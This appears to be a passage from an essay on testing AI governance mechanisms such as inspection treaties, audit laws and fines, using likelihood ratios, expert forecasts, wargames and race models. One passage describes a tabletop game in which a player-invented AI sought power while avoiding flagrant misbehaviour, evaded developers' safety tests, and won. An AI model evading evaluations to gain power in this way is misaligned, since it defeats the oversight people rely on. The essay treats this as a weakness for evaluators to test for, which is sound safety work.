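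Fairfield and Charman would drop the four categories because evidence differs in degree and the likelihood ratio already measures the degree. They prefer a logarithmic scale like the one for loudness, on which the weight of evidence in decibels is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. They suggest treating evidence as decisive at about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. A failure in the stronger test above carries about 8.5 decibels against the design, and even the doubly decisive test in the table carries only 13. But they concede that putting numbers on this kind of evidence involves a good deal of arbitrariness. The labels seem a reasonable shorthand when nobody can justify choosing 10 percent over 15, as long as anyone who calls something a smoking gun can say roughly how often it would turn up if the claim were false.

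### Severe tests

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) says that a claim passes a severe test if the result agrees with it and the test would very probably have produced a worse result had the claim been false. In the first worked example, 70 percent of unsound designs fail, so the test is moderately severe. If the inspectors know in advance where the clusters are, almost any regime will pass, so a pass is no evidence that the regime is sound.

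Mayo thinks likelihood ratios alone can hide this problem. For example, a single white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, so it favours "90 percent of swans are white" over that claim by an infinite ratio. But one swan is a very weak test of whether the figure is 90 percent or 30.

Her other complaint is about hypotheses that someone picks after seeing the data. Suppose an agency tracks twenty measures of safety during a pilot programme, and each has a 5 percent chance of improving by luck. Even if the programme is useless, at least one measure will improve in 64 percent of pilots. If the agency announces only the measure that improved, and treats it as the one the programme was always meant to affect, its likelihood ratio may look impressive.

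A Bayesian can answer part of this. Fairfield and Charman advise treating "this source stated X" as the evidence, instead of X itself. Here, the evidence is that an agency with twenty measures to choose from reported a success. That would happen 64 percent of the time even with a useless programme, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed about 1.6. But this works only if readers know about the other nineteen measures, so the agency needs to name its main measure before the pilot starts. The two schools largely agree on that practical point, although Mayo denies that Bayesian methods can fully account for severity.

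### Why a chain is easier to refute than to confirm

If a mechanism's causal chain has five independent links, each with a 90 percent chance of holding, the chain has a 59 percent chance of holding (0.9⁵). A test that lowers one link's probability to 30 percent lowers the chain's to about 20 percent (0.9⁴ × 0.3). But a test that made one link certain would raise the chain's probability only to 66 percent, because the other four could still break. To raise it to 95 percent, tests would have to bring every link to about 99 percent.

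However, lowering a link from 90 to 30 percent takes strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1/21. The stronger test above has a ratio of 1/7, so it would lower the link only to 56 percent and the chain to 37 percent.

When links share a cause, the chain is more likely to hold than if they were independent with the same individual chances, but bad news about that cause lowers confidence in the chain much more. Suppose all five links depend on strong political support, which has a 90 percent chance. With support, each link holds 98 percent of the time, and without it, 20 percent. Each link still has about a 90 percent chance, but the chain has an 81 percent chance, compared with 59 percent if the links were independent, because the failures tend to happen together. Now suppose a test casts so much doubt on political support that each link's chance drops to 30 percent. The chain's chance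 then falls to 12 percent.

A second safeguard can also make up for a failed link. If inspectors find only 30 percent of hidden clusters but whistleblowers report 60 percent of those the inspectors miss, the two together detect 72 percent, which raises the figure for the whole chain from 20 percent to 47. An opponent who has shown that inspections fail therefore still has to show that nothing else would catch the cheats. If supporters rely on whistleblowers, they should have evidence that whistleblowers would report cheating, particularly at the secret military sites where inspectors are likely to do worst.

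### Claims of "never" and claims of "usually"

If supporters claim that nobody can evade an inspection regime, one confirmed evasion refutes the claim. If they claim that inspectors find at least nine in ten hidden clusters, a single miss hardly matters, because the claim allows for one miss in ten. Testing this claim requires knowing how often inspectors miss. If they find nine in ten on average, they will miss four or more out of ten only about 1 percent of the time, so four misses in ten would be strong evidence against the claim.

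No number of successes can establish that evasion never happens. Suppose inspectors find thirty out of thirty clusters. Inspectors who miss one cluster in ten would do this only 4 percent of the time, so we can be fairly sure that these inspectors miss fewer than that. But inspectors who miss one in a hundred would do it 74 percent of the time, so the result doesn't rule out that miss rate.

When the other side can learn, this distinction does less to protect the claim that a mechanism "usually" works. A trick that defeats the inspectors once may work every time, and a government that wants to cheat will choose it over methods that fail. One evasion in a trial should therefore lower confidence a lot if others could copy it, but only a little if it came from luck, such as an inspector falling ill. The detection rate in a trial applies to real use only if the people hiding the clusters tried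 as hard as a real violator would.

Inspectors who usually find hidden clusters aren't enough for a treaty meant to prevent even one breakout to superintelligence. If ten groups each hid a cluster, inspectors with a 90 percent chance of finding each one would still miss at least one 65 percent of the time. The treaty would also have to deter most groups from trying, or have other ways to catch those the inspectors miss.

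### Repeated tests

If a mechanism fails two separately designed tests, and each failure has a likelihood ratio of 1/7, the ratios multiply to 1/49 and confidence falls from 50 to 2 percent. Five independent failures in the weak test, with a ratio of 2/3 each, lower confidence from 50 to 12 percent, about as far as one failure in the strong test. But multiplying is only valid if each new ratio takes the earlier results into account. If the same players rerun the same script and would almost certainly reach the same outcome, the second failure has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change confidence.

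As a rule of thumb, Fairfield and Charman would often treat similar information from similar sources as one piece of evidence. Their example is an informant who tells a researcher the same story that a newspaper printed seven months earlier, and who may have read it there.

Repeating a test can add little information. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had language models forecast the results of economics experiments, then ran the identical requests again. The two sets of forecasts had an average correlation of about 0.97. Forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra moved by 0.011 standard deviations between runs but missed the actual results by an average of 0.098. (A standard deviation measures how widely an outcome varies from person to person.) Someone who used the difference between runs to estimate that model's error would have underestimated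 it by a factor of about nine.

Exercises with human players have the same problem if one team writes all the scenarios or all the players come from the same few think tanks. If the results of *n* exercises have an average correlation of *r*, their average is worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent exercises. Ten exercises with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8, and adding more at that correlation can't raise the total above 2. Three exercises with different scriptwriters and kinds of players would be better, if they were chosen so that a fault in one is unlikely to recur in the others.

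### Forecasts recorded in advance

Likelihood ratios are easy to adjust after the result is known. If a design fails, its supporters may decide that the test was so harsh that even a good design would probably have failed, while opponents of a design that passes may decide that anything would have passed. To prevent this, each side should write down before the test the probability that the design will fail if it is sound and the probability that it will fail if it is unsound.

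A recorded forecast also shows whether a result was unexpected. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave strangers "lost" wallets with different amounts of money inside. Economists predicted that people would return 69 percent of the wallets with no money, 69 percent of those with $13 and 66 percent of those with $94. The actual figures were 39, 57 and 66 percent. Without the forecasts, we could easily believe now that everyone already knew people return fuller wallets more often.

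Experts predict experimental results fairly well as a group but much worse individually. *Predicting Experimental Results* compared the forecasts of 208 academic experts with the outcomes of 15 treatments in an online experiment. The experts' average forecast correlated at 0.77 with the outcomes and did better than 96 percent of the individual forecasters. Evans and colleagues reviewed 104 papers with such forecasts and looked at how often forecasters could pick the better of two policies. Some ways of combining the forecasts beat random guessing, but others did not.

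Another large set of forecasts comes from a website where researchers post studies so that others can predict the results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was again quite informative, but forecasters overestimated the effects. Expertise in the field did not make them more accurate, and the more confident forecasters were less accurate.

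Practical experience may help people predict a trial's result more than academic expertise does. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) studied trials by "nudge units", teams that test small changes such as a reworded official letter. Most forecasters overestimated the effects, but people who ran nudges for a living were almost perfectly calibrated. Inspectors and auditors might similarly predict a trial of their own work better than professors would, though they have more reason to want it to succeed.

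If supporters predict that an audit law will cut incidents by 30 percent and a pilot finds a 15 percent cut, the result is strong evidence against their forecast but much weaker evidence against the law, because forecasts often run high even for mechanisms that work. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts to correct for such errors and giving more weight to forecasters with a good record. A legislature could do the same when it sets the threshold for a pilot.

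AI forecasts are now an easy way to get a second opinion on what a study will find. Vivalt gave GPT-6 Astra the plans of 21 economics studies whose results came out after the model's training data ended. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a simple benchmark that used the average effect in the other papers. The stated uncertainty of five of the six models she tested was also roughly right, since about 75 to 83 percent of the results fell inside ranges that should have contained 80 percent of them.

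Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments on many individuals, with results that researchers can measure soon afterwards. A pilot of an audit rule is at least somewhat similar to those experiments, but a treaty between a few governments is not, and there is no comparable record of forecasts for treaties, by people or by AI. For a trial of treaty inspectors, it would still make sense to ask a few dozen people for the two failure probabilities and use the averages, instead of relying on whoever sounds most certain.

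## Tabletop exercises and wargames with human players

A government can watch people try to operate a treaty, even though nobody has a record of how well people forecast treaties. In a tabletop exercise, people play officials or company executives and discuss how they would respond to a scripted scenario. In a wargame, opposing players make decisions that change what happens next. Organisers often use the two names loosely, so it helps to check what the players did. In *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016), a commentary for the American think tank RAND, the researcher Yuna Huh Wong suggests identifying a wargame by whether it has at least two opposing sides, each with an equal opportunity to affect the outcome.

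### How an exercise works

Suppose a government wants to try out the MIRI treaty before signing it. The exercise's designers might start by creating one team each for the United States, China, two AI companies and the treaty's inspectors, and giving each team a private briefing on its aims and resources. The scenario might open with a report that someone has moved several thousand chips out of a monitored site.

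Play then goes in turns, each of which may represent anything from a day to two years. The teams negotiate and write down their moves, some of them in secret. An adjudicator then decides the combined effect of the moves and describes the new situation. After the last turn, the players explain in a debrief why they acted as they did. Wong recommends using the debrief to ask what would have to be true for the group's conclusions to be wrong.

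According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), a simple decision game takes an hour or two, while a full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to plan.

The adjudicator strongly influences the result. Under rigid adjudication, written rules and sometimes dice settle what happens. For example, the rules might give inspectors a 70 percent chance of finding the chips each turn. Under free adjudication, an expert or a panel decides. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, puts more weight on the outcomes of rigid games, provided that the rules represent reality well. He then chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, and he points out that the organisers of a free game often need a particular situation to arise by a particular turn. The umpires then invent whatever events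 would produce it, so the outcome can't show which side would have won.

Rigid rules have their own drawback in games about AI treaties, because nobody knows the right numbers to put in them. If the designers guess that inspectors have a 70 percent chance of success, the inspectors will succeed about 70 percent of the time, and we will have learned nothing about how well inspection works. A game designer makes a similar point in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, writing that games can't credibly predict how a new weapon will perform. The detection rate has to come from a field trial, and the game can then show what governments might do if they knew it.

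### Which games can test a mechanism

In a 2020 dissertation, the game designer Elizabeth Bartels divided policy games into four types, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. The examples in this table are invented.

| Type | What the organisers do | Example for an audit law |
|---|---|---|
| System exploration | Draw out how experts think a problem works and how it may develop | Officials and developers play through the first serious audit finding |
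| Alternative conditions | Vary the conditions and compare the players' decisions | Half the groups play with compulsory audits and half without |
| Innovation | Look for options that nobody has considered | Players devise a response to a developer that locks its auditors out |
| Evaluation | Judge the players' actions against a standard | Observers check whether the agency halts an unsafe release within 48 hours |

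Alternative-conditions games can test a mechanism by comparing what happens with and without it, and evaluation games can test it against a failure condition that both sides accept beforehand. The best test would do both, by measuring how many groups meet the 48-hour standard with the audit law and how many meet it without.

System exploration and innovation are more useful while people are still drafting the rule, before there is a failure condition to test.

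### Whether a game can refute a mechanism

Wong argues in a RAND commentary that a wargame cannot prove a theory. A game leaves out too much of the real world, and the same players might produce a different result on another day for reasons that are hard to identify. But Wong thinks a game can help disprove a theory. If a good scenario and a believable series of events lead to a result that contradicts the theory, the theory may be wrong. How seriously to take the result depends on the game's rules and how well people played.

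The most convincing fault a game can expose in a mechanism is a missing power, because anyone can check it outside the game. Rubel describes an exercise in which a state's emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally instead of waiting for it to arrive. Once the agency knew this, it didn't matter how realistic the exercise had been. An AI regulator might similarly discover that its bill doesn't allow it to enter a data centre without the owner's consent.

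A game can also reveal a move that the drafters did not plan for. For example, if the inspectors in a game accused China of hiding chips, the Chinese team might use its veto under the MIRI draft to stop the investigation. A careful reader could also find this problem, but a player who wants to win has more reason to look for it. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped develop crisis games for the Kennedy administration, remarked that no one can list the things that would never occur to them. Such a move is stronger evidence against the treaty the more likely a real government is to make it and the less the other members could do about it.

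It is hard to show with a game that a mechanism gives its parties an incentive to defect. A team may break the treaty because a real government would benefit from cheating, because the designers' scoring system rewards it, or because its players are bored. The defection is stronger evidence if the players can explain what a real government would have gained, and if teams in games by other designers also defect.

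More generally, Rubel regards what people learn from a wargame as "indicative". A game can show that one event might lead to another, but someone still has to judge whether it would in reality. Rubel also warns that games can produce "valid-looking garbage", often because of artifacts, the wargamers' term for results that come from a flaw in the game. One flaw is that players take more risks than real commanders, since nobody will die and nothing happens after the last turn. In Cold War games, players often lost groups of amphibious ships because they left them in exposed positions.

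Dice can cause artifacts too. In one game at the Naval War College, a small fleet crushed a larger one after five lucky rolls in a row. Each roll had a 20 percent chance, so the odds of all five were about 3 in 10,000. A player complained that it was "a dice game, not a capabilities game".

Repetition across games does not necessarily make a finding reliable. Rubel describes a military organisation that gave more weight to recurring findings, although the same senior experts often attended successive games and were likely to repeat their opinions. The same event can also mean different things in different games. A type of ship that sinks in two games may look vulnerable, but the umpires in one may have sunk it on purpose to see how commanders would handle the report. Rubel therefore objects to pooling results from games that were not designed to be compared.

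### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a game about a race to build very advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew lessons from 43 games played over nearly 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. They call it a tabletop exercise, but it counts as a wargame here because it has opposing teams whose moves change what happens.

Most games had eight to twelve players, and the standard design has four teams, two for governments and two for technology companies. In each turn, which represents two years, a team takes up to two policy actions of its own devising and decides how to spend its research effort, and it can keep either secret. The facilitator works out the results and tracks each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the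 steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

No team chose to delay deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost all the games. The teams playing companies spent a lot of time persuading governments that safety mattered, then tended to neglect it themselves until the end. Players did sometimes pause development earlier, before anyone had built the most advanced systems, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this often prevented a catastrophe. The games therefore count against relying on a developer to stop voluntarily at the last moment, but not against a pause that governments arrange in advance.

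Agreements also did badly. In a few games, the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology together. The facilitator could then ask each team in secret whether it would comply or try to defect, and made defection harder if the teams had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity defected. This is some evidence against the assumption that parties would comply with a treaty like MIRI's. But the facilitator's question prompted every team to consider cheating, and the facilitator decided how hard cheating would be, so the games can't show whether real inspectors would have caught it.

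The refusal to delay should count for less the more often we would see it in these games even if real companies were cautious. We might see it often because of the artifact that Rubel describes. Teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when they had nothing to gain by waiting, whereas a real company that delays a release can still release the model next month.

In at least 25 of the 43 games, however, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, and many people in that movement worry about AI risk. We would expect such people to delay more readily than a typical executive, so it is a little surprising that none did. But they may have been acting out their existing beliefs about reckless companies. On balance, the result is weak evidence against voluntary restraint.

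The records are also thin, because the three people who ran the games filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43. They had also designed the games, and they interpreted the results and wrote them up with a fourth colleague, who had not run any games and who collected their recollections in a structured session. Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclose all of this. The 43 games were also not 43 independent tests, since the rules and facilitators were largely the same.

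Some of the lessons also follow partly from the rules. For example, the facilitators observed that governments reacted slowly and companies outpaced them. But they had designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and so that AI would progress faster than they thought most likely. (They add that real progress turned out closer to the game's pace than they had expected.) It would have been more informative if governments had kept up despite these rules.

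In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" based on research into how to govern frontier AI, but they left the games that used it out of the analysis. Those games would probably be more useful for testing a mechanism, especially if some groups played the same scenario without the policy tree.

### The RAND exercises

RAND has run many exercises with people closer to real power. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played members of a Cabinet during a crisis. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had government backing, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second of two turns, a competitor's model appeared with equal capabilities and few safety constraints. It was open-weight,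 so anyone could download and run it.

The difficulties officials had in the exercises are a different kind of evidence from their recommendations. The last column of this table gives possible ways to test the recommendations.

| What happened in the exercises | What participants wanted | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis | Thresholds for escalation, agreed in advance | Give half the groups such thresholds and time their decisions |
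| They had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks | Independent government capacity to evaluate models | Give half the groups an independent evaluation, which is sometimes wrong |
| International negotiations were too slow for the crisis | Multilateral frameworks that can start working quickly | Have teams from several countries play together, with and without a framework |

The slow debate over whether there was a crisis is weak evidence against any mechanism that depends on governments responding within days but doesn't define what they should respond to. The recommendation to agree on thresholds in advance is plausible, but nobody in the exercises tried it. With thresholds, the officials might have argued just as long about whether the attacks had crossed them.

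Rubel would be stricter still, and does not count an event as a wargame if its only data are what participants said. Rubel mentions the insiders' term for such an event, BOGSAT, or "Bunch of Guys Sitting around a Table". That standard seems too harsh for these exercises, because the officials had roles and faced a developing crisis. But the script determined much of what they could do. It introduced the open-weight model to remove the leverage that governments had in the first turn, so their lack of leverage afterwards is not a finding.

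RAND's American series, Infinite Potential, is larger. Girven, who helps to run it, counts 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasts two hours, so runs averaged about 13 players. The scenarios concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In one, China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, while an American company claims to have it already and asks Washington for support. Common themes from six runs of that scenario included a need for credible technical verification. This shows that officials would value verification, but not that anyone can provide it. Girven says the purpose of the series is preparedness, not prediction.

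*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on another scenario, in which someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and starts a pandemic. The exercise ran ten times with 119 participants, who gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. But their policy recommendations consistently depended on a few earlier judgements, such as whether AI is a "game changer" for biological weapons or only makes existing threats somewhat worse. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

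That dependence is more informative to someone designing a licence than the list of priorities. It suggests that support for licensing models will depend on how dangerous officials think AI is. A discussion can reveal what they think, but it can't settle whether they are right. Measurements of how much AI helps novices with a harmless stand-in for weapons work would be better evidence on that question.

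### Changing which country wants a pause

In AI Futures, another tabletop exercise, people play governments, AI companies, safety researchers and the AI systems. One participant has described two games. In one, the American administration was more competent and more worried about AI than the participant expects it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the competent and worried country, the remaining players behaved roughly as they expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

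The participant attributes this to bargaining power. If the talks fail, the United States can continue developing AI and probably win the race, at some risk of losing control of the technology. China therefore has good reason to accept almost any American offer that gives it a share of the benefits. When China proposes the pause, it has little to offer an American government that is ahead and isn't worried.

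The same treaty text could succeed in one case and fail in the other, so a supporter who predicts that the MIRI treaty will be adopted should state the side assumption that the United States wants it. The second game doesn't prove that a pause is unworkable. Supporters can't cite the first as proof that a pause would work either, because its designers had already assumed a willing and competent American government.

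Two games are too few to be sure that changing the country changed the outcome. The person playing the AI in the China game drew its goals at random from a mix of harmless and dangerous ones, and a different draw might have saved the humans. The scenario also began only about nine months before superintelligence, and another person involved thought the Chinese team could have pushed harder for a deal. A proper alternative-conditions test would keep the AI's goals and the starting date fixed and play each version perhaps ten times. That would take a lot of experts' time, which is one reason to have language models play the roles instead.

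The China game also showed a way that audits and licences could fail. The AI sought power but observed some ethical limits, and the American companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided. A human player invented that AI, so the game can't show that such systems are likely. But evaluators could test for this weakness directly by training a harmless test model to seek influence without breaking obvious rules and seeing whether their tests detect it.

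### How accurately role-play predicts real decisions

All these games assume that people playing a government or a company will decide roughly as the real one would. Kesten Green tested this with conflicts that had already ended. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) compared three ways of predicting what the parties had decided, and *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005) added three more conflicts, bringing the total to eight.

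The role-players were mostly university students. Each adopted a role from a written description, then read an account of the conflict up to the point of decision. They formed groups with one person per role and acted out the conflict until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within about an hour. They then matched their result to a list of three or four possible decisions (more for one conflict). Green calls this method simulated interaction. Other students read the same material and simply judged which decision was most likely, and experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, did the same by email. Green disguised most of the conflicts and excluded people who correctly recognised them.

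| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seek government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players and owners dispute revenue shares | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Manufacturer proposes selling appliances through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company attempts a takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
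| Steel company managers consider a new plant | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the Euphrates' water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Role-play was the most accurate method in every conflict. The game theorists did no better on average than students who guessed, and the more experienced ones did no better than the rest. Green asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts to estimate each method's accuracy beforehand, and their median guess was higher for game theorists (50 percent) than for role-play (40 percent).

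Using the most common decision from several groups worked better than relying on one group. The most common role-play decision was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. The exception was the artists' protest, where only 29 percent of the role-plays were right. Running more groups would probably not have helped there, because most groups made the same mistake.

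We can turn the average into a rough likelihood ratio. Suppose a conflict has four possible outcomes, and wrong role-plays are spread evenly over the three that don't happen. A group will then reach a given outcome 62 percent of the time if that outcome happens, and about 13 percent of the time if another one does. The ratio is nearly 5 to 1, so the role-play result is useful evidence, but weaker than the failed test in the earlier example, which had a ratio of 7 to 1.

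The studies covered eight conflicts, which Green says is a small sample. For six of them, someone compiled the list of options after the conflict was over, so the list was certain to include something close to the real outcome. A government facing a live crisis can't be sure that its own list does.

Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, replied to reviewers of the earlier study, including the concern that the researchers expected role-play to do well and might have influenced the participants. Armstrong argued that most of the biases favoured the game theorists, who had volunteered, had no time limit and knew that Green would publish their names. That is a fair point, but Armstrong was not a neutral judge, because Armstrong had collected much of the data in earlier studies and arranged for the journal to accept Green's paper if it answered the reviewers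 reasonably. Armstrong also wanted believers in game theory to repeat the work, and suggested that experts who compare a conflict with similar past cases might forecast well at a lower cost.

These results may not carry over to AI. The conflicts mostly had two or three sides, familiar interests and a single decision to be made soon. Only the water dispute was between governments. Nine of ten role-play groups got that one right, but students using unaided judgement were also right half the time. A treaty on AI would involve many decisions over decades, and the players would have to guess what the technology could do by then, because no briefing could tell them.

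It is also unclear how much the choice of players matters. Wong considers their expertise paramount, especially in games meant to explore a problem or test a theory. Green's students did well without special knowledge. In the steel company case, Green gave some groups a "natural leader" as chairman and put people with quantitative skills in the technical roles. Five of those eight groups were correct, as were five of the nine ordinary groups. Students may do well enough when a short briefing contains most of what matters and the possible outcomes are listed. An AI game is more likely to depend on things the designers did not know to include, so it probably needs experts.

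Role-play therefore seems most useful for narrow questions about a mechanism. For example, groups could act out what a developer does when auditors report a serious fault a week before a release. The developer might repair the fault, dispute the finding, or release the model and accept a fine. This situation resembles Green's industrial disputes much more than the future of a treaty does, and researchers could later compare the role-play's forecast with what real developers did.

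### When organisers override the result

Even a well-designed game provides little evidence if its sponsor can reverse an unwelcome result. The best-known case is Millennium Challenge, a large American military exercise in 2002. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who commanded the enemy side, struck first and sank much of the American fleet in the simulation. The organisers then put the ships back into play and restricted what his side could do, and Van Riper stepped down in protest.

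The organisers had a practical reason to bring the ships back, because the exercise had many days left to run and real troops were waiting to take part. The restrictions on the enemy are harder to defend, because once the organisers had ruled out the moves most likely to defeat the American plan, the plan would probably have succeeded whether or not it was any good.

Umpires are sometimes right to reverse a result. Before the battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese naval staff played through their plan, and the umpires restored an aircraft carrier that American bombers had sunk in the game. Rubel defends the decision because a lucky roll of the dice had given a hit to bombers of a kind that rarely hit ships, though historians often cite the reversal as a sign of overconfidence. Rubel thinks the planners made their serious mistake when someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed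 the Japanese fleet while it was attacking Midway. They seem to have ignored the question because their plan depended on surprise and they had no time to make another. American carriers did ambush the fleet, and Japan lost four carriers.

Organisers can also steer a game without reversing anything. In the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, they pressed the small group playing America's national leaders to decide quickly and aggressively. This let the commanders below them strike first and win easily. The assessment written afterwards praised the computer networks that had made such speed possible. Rubel, who watched the game, thought the unrealistic leadership invalidated this conclusion.

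A ministry that has spent two years negotiating an AI treaty will not want to hear that its inspectors failed in a game. Even if it doesn't interfere with the game, it may ignore the result. Dougherty's *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames* reports that this happened with several pandemic exercises before COVID-19. Wong also notes that people who develop a concept and sponsor a game about it don't usually invite those who are hostile to the concept.

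Rubel recommends a disinterested sponsor, or at least disinterested analysts who can't lose their jobs over an uncomfortable result. Contractors are a doubtful choice because they usually hope for another contract. The head of the sponsoring organisation should also hear the results directly from the people who ran the game, before staff can soften them. For a treaty game, it would make sense to let the treaty's opponents play the states that want to cheat. The organisers should also publish every move they disallowed or reversed, with their reasons, so that readers can judge whether the treaty held up only because the umpires intervened.

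## Mathematical models and simulations with AI players

A mathematical model is a set of assumptions precise enough for us to calculate what follows from them. No umpire can overrule the result, but it depends on assumptions the modeller chose.

Models can provide stronger evidence against a mechanism than for it. If a fine fails to deter a company in a model that assumes inspectors catch every offence and courts collect every fine, it will also fail in reality, where inspectors and courts do worse. If the fine does deter the company in that model, this is only weak evidence that it would work in reality, because the assumptions rule out most of the ways it could fail.

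The hard part is making sure that every assumption favours the mechanism. For example, models often assume that companies care only about money, but a supporter may object that some managers obey the law anyway.

### A fine in a race between two developers

Suppose two developers are racing to release similar products, and each can be cautious or hurry. If both are cautious, they share the market. If only one hurries, it takes most of the market. If both hurry, they still share the market but pay for more accidents. This table gives a developer's profit in millions of dollars (the numbers are invented).

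| | Rival is cautious | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is cautious | 50 | 0 |
| Developer hurries | 80 | 40 |

A developer earns $30 million more by hurrying than by being cautious if its rival is cautious, and $40 million more if its rival hurries. Both developers therefore hurry and earn $40 million each, although they would earn $50 million each if both were cautious.

Now suppose a regulator fines a developer $100 million if it catches the developer hurrying. The expected fine for hurrying is $100 million times the chance of getting caught.

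| Chance of getting caught | Profit from hurrying, rival cautious (caution earns 50) | Profit from hurrying, rival hurries (caution earns 0) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 20 | Both hurry |
| 35% | 45 | 5 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 50% | 30 | −10 | Both are cautious |

The fine stops working when the detection rate falls below 30 percent, because a developer then earns more by hurrying, whatever its rival does. Above 40 percent, it earns more by being cautious, again whatever its rival does. Between 30 and 40 percent, each developer does best by matching the other, so the fine works only if each expects the other to comply. In general, the detection rate has to exceed the extra profit from hurrying divided by the fine.

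The detection rate here has to be the share of offenders who end up paying the fine. If inspectors catch 60 percent of offenders but courts uphold only half of the fines, the effective rate is 30 percent, and the fine is close to failing.

A fine of $20 million would fail even if the regulator caught every offender, because hurrying is worth at least $30 million. A supporter could reply, perhaps correctly, that an offender would also lose customers. In the model, that loss would have to exceed $10 million, even with perfect detection. The supporter can then look for evidence that customers react that strongly.

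Whether a fine deters also depends on the size of the profits at stake. If every profit in the first table were ten times larger, hurrying would be worth $300 million or more, and a $100 million fine would deter nobody. This counts against fixed fines for the most valuable AI systems, but not against fines set as a share of revenue.

A detection rate of 50 percent works in a mathematical model, but only if developers know the rate, believe it and respond to it. Experiments can test whether people respond to penalties in this way.

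### Published models of AI races

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, compared a model of an AI race with the choices of more than 300 people, who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which advanced one step, or unsafe development, which advanced one and a half steps and paid more. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of ending the race. When the race ended, the leader won a prize of 100 points but could lose everything they had earned, a setback that worked rather like a fine. The chance of this loss rose with the share of unsafe choices the leader had made, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

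Their model uses evolutionary game theory. Players in a population follow simple strategies, and instead of calculating the best move, they tend to copy strategies that earn more and occasionally switch at random. When the maximum risk is 10 percent, the most common strategy is to be unsafe in every round. At 60 percent, it is to start unsafe and then copy the rival's last move, and at 90 percent, to start safe and then copy. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the predicted shares of unsafe choices at these three risk levels, under the model's standard settings, as 99, 98 and 2 percent.

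Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the groups of people facing a maximum risk of 60 percent and those facing 90 percent. A regulator who had trusted the standard settings would have expected the higher risk to end almost all unsafe development.

The model fits the data better when imitation is close to random. Under the best-fitting settings, a player has only a 52 percent chance of copying someone who earned ten points more, compared with near certainty under the standard settings. Fernández Domingos and Han say the model reproduces the broad pattern of the results. But they chose the best-fitting settings using the same data, so the match is weak evidence that the model would predict the effect of a new penalty.

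The state of the race did predict people's choices. They were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so, and they tended to be less safe when they fell behind. This resembles the middle range of the worked game, in which each developer matches the other. However, these findings came from an exploratory analysis, and both of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed.

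Other models also include AI users. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users decide when to adopt a system and how often to check its outputs, while developers decide whether to build it safely. Strong punishment makes safe development more attractive, and weak enforcement lets unsafe strategies persist or even dominate. But the modellers set the strength of the punishment. The model has no regulator who could run short of money or give in to lobbying, so it can't test whether enforcement would stay strong.

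Many race models also assume that the winner takes everything. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that several AI products may coexist. If a developer in the worked game gained only $10 million by hurrying, a detection rate just above 10 percent would deter it. A model that assumes a single winner can therefore make a fine that would work appear ineffective.

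Computers can now check the mathematics of such models. *The Two Genie Game* (2026), a model of AI governance based on audits, uses the proof-checking language Lean and shows which results are proved from first principles and which rest on an extra assumption. This is good practice, but Lean can only confirm that a conclusion follows from the assumptions, not that real auditors behave as the model assumes.

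### Agent-based simulation

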